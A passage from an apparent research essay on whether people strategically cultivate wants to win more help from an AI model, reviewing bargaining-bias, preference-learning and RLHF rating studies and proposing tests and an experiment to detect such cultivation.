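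These students had changed their beliefs about the judge, but they wanted money throughout. Pairs who didn't list their weaknesses ran up about twice as much in legal fees. That doesn't prove the bias was a by-product, because the sellers who acquired a taste for selling also did worse as a pair, although neither could gain by giving up that taste alone. Better evidence comes from a 1995 version of the experiment, in which some students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. They were more likely to settle than students who knew from the start, which suggests that people read the evidence with their own side in mind. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

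Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment. Knowing one's role in advance again made settlement less likely, but by much less than before. They consider the replication successful, although one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect on settlement. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the bias was also smaller, falling from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.65 in judgements of a fair settlement and from 0.93 to 0.39 in predictions of the judge's award.

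Outside the laboratory, a biased belief is harder to distinguish from a bargaining tactic. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) studied which school districts teachers' unions and school boards treat as comparable to their own when they negotiate pay. Each side tends to choose districts whose salaries support its case. A union official may sincerely believe that better-paying districts are the right comparison, or may name them because they help the union's case, which would be a change in what the official reports rather than in what the official believes.

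An advantage doesn't always change what people claim for themselves. Earlier research suggested that people who earn the role of proposing how to split some money keep more of it than people who get the role by chance. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments, with more than 1,250 participants in total, that failed to reproduce this effect.

### Sacred issues and slow changes

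Negotiators sometimes call an issue sacred, meaning that nothing could compensate them for giving way on it. Ann Tenbrunsel and co-authors found in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (2009) that sacred issues did more damage to negotiations when people had good alternatives to a deal than when they had poor ones. Some people with poor alternatives may have called an issue sacred only as a bluff. Others may have held the principle sincerely but been unable to hold out for it. Neither explanation requires anyone to have adopted a new value because it was advantageous, so the finding is better evidence of when people act on a declared principle than of where the principle came from.

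The best evidence of changed wants comes from slower processes. *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), by the economist Samuel Bowles, surveys how markets, jobs and other institutions shape people's tastes and values. The sociologist Melvin Kohn, for example, found that people who direct their own work tend to value independence elsewhere in life, including in how they raise their children. These changed wants look like by-products of the work, since few people would choose how to raise their children to impress an employer. But the cause is uncertain, because people who already value independence may choose jobs that offer it.

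Bowles argued that we can't coherently evaluate an institution by people's preferences if we ignore how it helped produce them. The same applies to an assistant. If it gives Ana more time whenever she shows interest in family history, she may grow fonder of the subject because she gets so much help with it. Bernheim and colleagues offer a theory of how such changes could build up, but nobody seems to have measured how often people develop a lasting preference because a learner rewards it.

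### What behaviour alone can't reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about the limits of observation explains why a learner would struggle to notice. They divide the causes of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the function's scores into actions, including any mistakes. The learner sees only the actions. If Ana spends every evening on parish records, at least two explanations fit:

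- She enjoys the records, and she does what she enjoys.
- She finds the records dull, and she studies them because the assistant will give her more time.

Both explanations predict the same evenings, so watching more of them doesn't help a learner choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that a learner can't solve the problem by choosing the simplest explanation, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible ones. One absurd explanation is that Ana hates the records and always does what she hates. People dismiss it because they already know something about human beings, and a learner needs similar assumptions. But a general assumption that people are fairly sensible wouldn't rule out the second explanation on the list, because it describes a perfectly sensible person.

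Cultivation adds another difficulty. After a few months, the first explanation is true of both Ana and her neighbour, so even a learner that had somehow solved Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would find the same reward function and planner in each.

### Noisy answers and unreliable contradictions

A learner also has to distinguish changed wants from answers that never reflected a want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings companies use to train chatbots are answers of the second kind. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

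In a public dataset called PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In about a fifth of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 such conflicts over identical exchanges, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the researchers classified only conflicting ratings. The classification also relies partly on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange gives anyone a reason to hold an opinion.

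The inconsistencies can still affect results. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, people who contradicted themselves less rated the requests as about 13 points more harmful. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain them. They leave open whether removing the most inconsistent people would improve the trained model.

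Their proposed tests check whether a preference stays stable over time and when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with their other attitudes. Ana's passion for parish records would pass all of these tests. An assistant that gave more weight to people who passed would therefore favour Ana, who has spent months building up that passion, over Ben, who has never thought very hard about how much drafting help he needs.

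*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people say they value with what they reward. It used data from 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said how much seven qualities of a chatbot's answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. People who said they valued a quality, such as being factual, didn't clearly give higher ratings to answers with textual signs of it, such as numbers and names. But they did favour chatbots that other participants saw as strong on that quality. Whether people's words matched their ratings therefore depended on how the researchers measured the quality.

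Length was more strongly associated with the ratings than any other textual feature, although the survey never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. If a learner treated every mismatch between what people said and how they rated answers as a sign of lying, it would label many people as liars who had no obvious reason to lie.

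The study also shows that a short history reveals little about one person. Chen and colleagues found that people differ consistently in how much they reward length, but most participants had only about six conversations, and estimates from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half. The most useful personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. A household assistant would have much more data, but to notice a change in Ana's tastes it would have to estimate them twice, before and after the change.

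Ratings can also change while what people want stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare routes through a driving game with a fixed scoring system. They could change which routes people picked by showing them extra figures, training them or, in some cases, just rewording the question. If a company redesigned its rating screen in the same month it changed how its assistant divides time, a shift in ratings might come from the new screen.

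### Three ways to look for a changed want

These problems are less severe for a company studying thousands of users. Suppose its assistant starts giving more time to people who need more, and six months later the average need that users report has risen from 12 hours a week to 18. The company could divide the increase into two parts:

(reported need − current need) + (current need − need before the rule)

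The first part is exaggeration and the second is a changed want. To estimate the exaggeration, the company could promise that in certain weeks everyone will get a fixed share and the assistant will learn nothing from what they say or do. If users report needing 16 hours in those weeks, about two of the six extra hours were exaggeration. This works only if people believe the promise and adjust to it. Even then, some exaggeration would probably continue from habit and look like a real want, since some people kept up their changed behaviour after AI training had ended.

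For Ana alone, the comparison is much less informative. If she asks for nine hours in an ordinary week and seven in a fixed one, she may have been exaggerating in the ordinary week, or she may have had less to do in the fixed one. If she asks for nine in both, she probably does want nine, but that want could still be cultivated.

The remaining four hours might have nothing to do with the rule. To find out, the company could randomly assign users from the start to have shares that respond to their needs or shares that stay fixed. If average need rises to 13 hours among users with fixed shares, one of the four hours is ordinary change and the rule caused the other three. But an average effect of three hours could mean that the rule added three hours to everyone's needs, or that it added 12 for one user in four and none for the rest. The experiment can't show which users changed because of the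 rule, since nobody can be in both groups. It therefore can't settle the counterfactual test for Ana, which depends on what she would have wanted without the incentive.

A company that introduced the rule for everybody at once could look at timing instead. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 users take up an archival hobby in a normal month, and 25 do in the month after the announcement. If nothing else changed, the rule probably accounts for 15 of the 25. Each of them then has a 60% chance of having responded to the rule, unless the assistant knows something more about the person, such as that Ana's grandmother might have died that month. People may also have learned from the announcement that the assistant can search parish records, which is an innocent reason to become interested. To separate this effect from the rule's, the company could publicise what the assistant can do some months before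 it explains how the assistant divides its time. Timing would become less informative once people knew the company was looking at it, because anyone planning to cultivate a want would start early or wait.

### When the assistant guesses wrong

Ben loses two hours a week if the assistant fails to notice that Ana cultivated her need, and the neighbour loses the same amount if it wrongly discounts her need. The first mistake may also encourage others to copy Ana, while the second may lead people to hide new interests or avoid developing them.

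Let p be the chance that someone cultivated a want for leverage. Discounting it does more good than harm, on average, if

p × (harm of missing a cultivated want) > (1 − p) × (harm of discounting an innocent one)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the assistant should discount wants when p is above 50%. That would apply to all 25 new hobbyists, and ten of them would lose time for no good reason. If wronging an innocent person is three times as bad as missing a schemer, p has to be above 75%, and the assistant should not discount any of the hobbyists' wants. Wrongly discounting wants would also affect some groups more than others, because people whose wants change suddenly for innocent reasons have often just had a child, lost a relative or moved to a new country.

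A company can use what it learns about the group without judging individuals. If it finds that its rule makes the average user need three more hours, it can make everyone's share depend less on need. This reduces the incentive to cultivate wants, whether or not people do so strategically, but it also gives less help to people who had greater needs all along.

### An experiment on cultivation

Existing studies cover debaters, whose beliefs shift in minutes, and workers, whose values may take years to change, but not the timescales in between. To fill this gap, researchers could recruit people with no strong interest in family history, split them into four groups, and give each person an AI assistant for four months. Everyone would get some help with the subject, but the amount would depend on their group.

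| Group | How the researchers set each person's hours | What a rise in interest would include |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | The same every week | Ordinary change |
| **Lottery** | Extra hours at random, matching what the hidden-rule group gets | Also the effect of having more help |
| **Hidden rule** | More hours for more interest, without telling people | Also the effect of being rewarded for interest |
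| **Announced rule** | The same rule, explained at the start | Also the effect of knowing that interest pays |

The difference between the last two groups would be the best evidence of strategic cultivation. Some people would guess the hidden rule, so the researchers should ask about this afterward. They would also need to check whether people who knew the rule had earned more hours, since the extra help could itself increase their interest.

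After four months, the researchers would end the rule permanently, give everyone the same number of hours and offer real choices between money and further help with family history. They would repeat the offers six months later. Someone who had only pretended to be interested would have no reason to turn down the money. The researchers could also test whether the rule had changed people's idea of a fair share as well as their tastes, by paying them for accurately guessing how many hours an independent panel would award them.

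The researchers would need about 250 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is roughly how much the debaters' factual beliefs shifted. If wants shift as little as the debaters' donations did before they spoke, they would need about 6,800 in each group. Only a company with a very large number of users could easily run a study that big, and the users would have to agree to let it experiment on their tastes.
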